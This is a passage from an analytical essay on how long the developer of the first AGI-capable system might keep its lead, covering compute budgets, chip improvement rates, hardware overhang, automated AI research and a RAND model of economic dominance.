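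The value of such a lead depends on the task. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a system with a hundred times the computing would hardly do better. Where AGI-capable systems reach such a ceiling, smaller developers catch up and match the leader's performance from then on. In contests such as financial trading or a lawsuit, the side with the slightly better system can take most of the gain, so a leader could profit from even a short lead.

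Their analysis also covers abilities that appear suddenly. Language models have sometimes gone from failing at a task, such as adding three-digit numbers, to doing it well after a modest increase in computing power. If the last step to AGI is also sudden, the largest developer would have a complete monopoly for a while, because a system slightly below the threshold would be a poor substitute. If ability instead rises smoothly, rivals would have something nearly as good from the start.

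### Who can afford the growth?

Only buyers with growing budgets can increase their computing power 2.5-fold a year. Everyone else gets only the growth that comes from better chips, which is 32% to 49% a year. Epoch AI estimates that five large companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

A few large companies own most of the computing, so another of them is more likely than a newcomer to match or replace the first AGI-capable system. If chips and algorithms improve at the rates in the last row of the waiting-time table, a company with half the first developer's budget would need less than six months to match the system. A developer with a hundredth of the budget would need about three years, and a university department with a ten-thousandth would need about six. Cheaper computing would eventually let almost everyone afford such a system.

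The gap in budgets can also close much faster than chips improve, because a developer can raise the money in a single deal. A developer that persuades investors it can match an AGI-capable system could rent the necessary chips within months, if enough are available. Demonstrating AGI would itself give investors reason to believe this, but it would presumably also lead the owners of the largest machines to keep more of the capacity for themselves.

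Governments could lengthen the wait by controlling who gets new chips, since few companies make them. According to Gwern's essay, twenty manufacturers could produce chips with 130-nanometre features, an old process, but only five could do so at 22 or 20 nanometres, and the cost of a factory kept rising. A rival with a hundredth of the budget and no access to better chips would depend on better algorithms alone. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, the wait would be 4.2 years, only about a year longer than with new chips. Secrecy about algorithms would delay such a rival much more, raising the wait to 11.5 years.

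### Hardware overhang

Everything so far assumes that hardware limits AI. If the software is harder to invent, computing power could pass the necessary level years before anyone knows how to use it. Shulman and Sandberg called the resulting surplus a "hardware overhang". Sandberg explained in a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that once the software existed, its developer could run many copies of the new system at once, or a faster or larger version.

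He argued that if the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will arrive as soon as someone can barely afford the hardware. Little computing will be left over for extra copies, so further progress will have to wait for more machines. If the software is hard to write, hardware will have grown far beyond what one copy needs by the time the software is ready, and progress could be very rapid from the start. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, similarly concluded that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may already be good enough to run the first human-level AI far faster than a person thinks.

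Sandberg leaned towards software as the bottleneck. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. He suspected that the important ideas had to come one after another, so that 10,000 people working for a year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* argued instead, with about 60% confidence, that the availability of computing would be the most important influence on how fast AI advances, partly because researchers with more computing can test more ideas. Progress since 2010 fits the second view better, since developers have greatly improved their models by training larger ones, though new methods have also contributed a great deal.

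Modern AI also creates an overhang that Sandberg's easy-software case leaves out, because today's models need far more computing to train than to run, a point made in the 2017 post. Sandberg assumed that running the first system would take nearly all the computing its developer could afford. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 290,000 H100s for 100 days and, at the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, produce a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Even at 10% utilisation, the same chips could generate roughly 5 million tokens a second, enough to run 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

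A developer could therefore have a large workforce of copies on the day training ended, even if it had spent all its money on the training run. The workforce would be much smaller if human-level work took more computing than ordinary answers do. If each copy had to try a thousand approaches in parallel, the same machine would support only about a hundred copies.

An overhang could shorten the first system's lead in two ways. Copies of the system could work on a successor, which would probably belong to the same owner. Or the software could be leaked or published, and other people could run it on chips they already have. Those chips are plentiful, since buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that publishing a model's parameters spreads its abilities completely and irreversibly. Matching the leader would then take days, regardless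 of how fast computing grows.

Sandberg thought it was hard to argue consistently that human-level AI will arrive late and then improve smoothly, because hardware would keep accumulating in the meantime. A hardware slowdown makes that combination possible. If the software arrives ten years from now and budgets stay flat, the same money will buy 54 times as much computing as it does today if chips improve by 49% a year, and 16 times as much if they improve by 32%. At 10% a year, it will buy only 2.6 times as much, which adds little to the hardware overhang.

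### AI that improves AI

An AGI-capable system could also change the growth rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers systems that can do all of AI research, from choosing questions to running experiments. A developer can install a better algorithm on the chips it already has, so software progress isn't subject to the objection, often made by sceptics, that such systems couldn't build better chips fast enough to cause runaway progress.

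Automated research could shorten or lengthen a lead, depending on whether rivals get the improvements. Suppose it makes algorithms improve four times as fast, so that threefold annual progress becomes 81-fold (3⁴). If everyone learns of the improvements, a rival with a hundredth of the budget can match the original system in just under a year. If the leader keeps them secret and outside research stops, the rival can rely only on better chips and needs 11.5 years. By then the leader's system could be far better than the original. Nobody has shown that research could stay that fast for even a year, particularly if the automated researchers had to share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments.

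Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models this competition between two economies. It treats AGI as able to replace human workers completely, and assumes that the systems work reliably and stay under control. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months. The central equation is:

yearly change in technology gap = initial advantage + λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

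Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. If λ is negative, imitation shrinks the lead. At λ = −0.15, a lead with nothing else to sustain it halves in about 4.6 years. If λ is positive, the lead reinforces itself because better AI speeds up the leader's own research. β measures how much the leader learns by using its AI more widely. Other equations cover hardware, which limits how widely each side can use its AI. The richer side can afford to expand its hardware.

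Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs had a positive λ.

These shares are not probabilities, and much of the result comes from the range chosen for λ. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing research from the start. The results are easier to interpret when those runs are separated from the rest.

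| | Approximate runs | Gap closes | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing research (λ above 0) | 2,500 | 0% | 78% |
| Lead fades through imitation (λ below 0) | 1,500 | 56% | 5% |

The upper limit for λ also rests on rough assumptions. Sytsma assumed that automated research would speed up software progress fourfold, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that three-quarters of the leader's advantage would leak to the follower. If more leaked, the upper limit would be lower and fewer runs would end in dominance.

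Almost all of the remaining extreme cases came from hardware. In 80 runs, the leader's higher income paid for more computing, which let it use AI more widely, learn more and earn still more. These runs are the model's best case for a lead based on computing alone, but they make up only about 2% of the total. Such a lead is also easier to stop. Sytsma tested having the follower restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow its construction once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12% of those with it.

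Better chips would be a slower route to a runaway lead than better software. *Limits of Superintelligence* (2016), a post on a personal blog, argued that after the end of Moore's law a joule of electricity would yield a fixed amount of machine intelligence, so further progress would depend on industrial output. That was too pessimistic, since AI chips have kept getting more efficient, but industrial output still matters. An AI that designed a much better chip would still need someone to manufacture it, and an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. A design that existing factories could make would reach customers sooner, but the manufacturer might also sell the chips to the leader's rivals.

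### What slower hardware would change

Slower hardware progress delays a more powerful successor, but by less than the 5.8 to 8.3 years that chips alone would take, because developers also improve their algorithms. The delay depends on whether algorithms keep improving as quickly when computing grows more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the two slow down together. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year while computing grew 2.5-fold a year, then under their assumption algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.6-fold a year when computing grows by 49% a year, and 1.4-fold when it grows by 32%.

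The table measures progress in effective computing, which is the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The rival's budget stays fixed in every row, so the rival doesn't benefit from the larger budgets in the first row.

| Case | A successor has ten times the effective computing | A rival with a hundredth of the budget matches the first system |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets, chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates | 1.1 years | 3.1 years |
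| Flat budgets, chips improve 49% a year, algorithms unaffected | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Flat budgets, chips improve 49% a year, algorithms slow too | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| Flat budgets, chips improve 32% a year, algorithms slow too | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |

Even in the slowest case, a system with ten times the effective computing arrives within four years. Four years is much longer than the seven weeks that the median leading model now stays in first place, but much shorter than the working life of a power station or a chip factory. The owner of the first AGI-capable system would have time to earn a great deal from it but would still have to plan for its replacement.

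Matching the system at a lower cost takes longer in every case, and the figures for a rival are probably less reliable. Those figures depend on algorithmic improvements spreading freely, which has been roughly true so far because researchers publish, change jobs and release open models. A company that believed it had built an AGI-capable system would have strong reasons to stop all three. But the system would attract more imitators than any earlier one, some with budgets close to the company's.

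The more slowly chips improve, the longer an owner can keep using existing ones. If chips improve by 49% a year, it would take almost six years for newer ones to make an H100 not worth running. At 32% it would take 8.3 years, and at 10% it would take 24, by which time the chip would probably have failed or lost its software support. Slower hardware progress doesn't protect the software in the same way, because once a better model runs on the same chips at the same cost, the owner has little reason to keep the old one. The machine that ran the first AGI-capable system could therefore still be in use years after its original software had been replaced.
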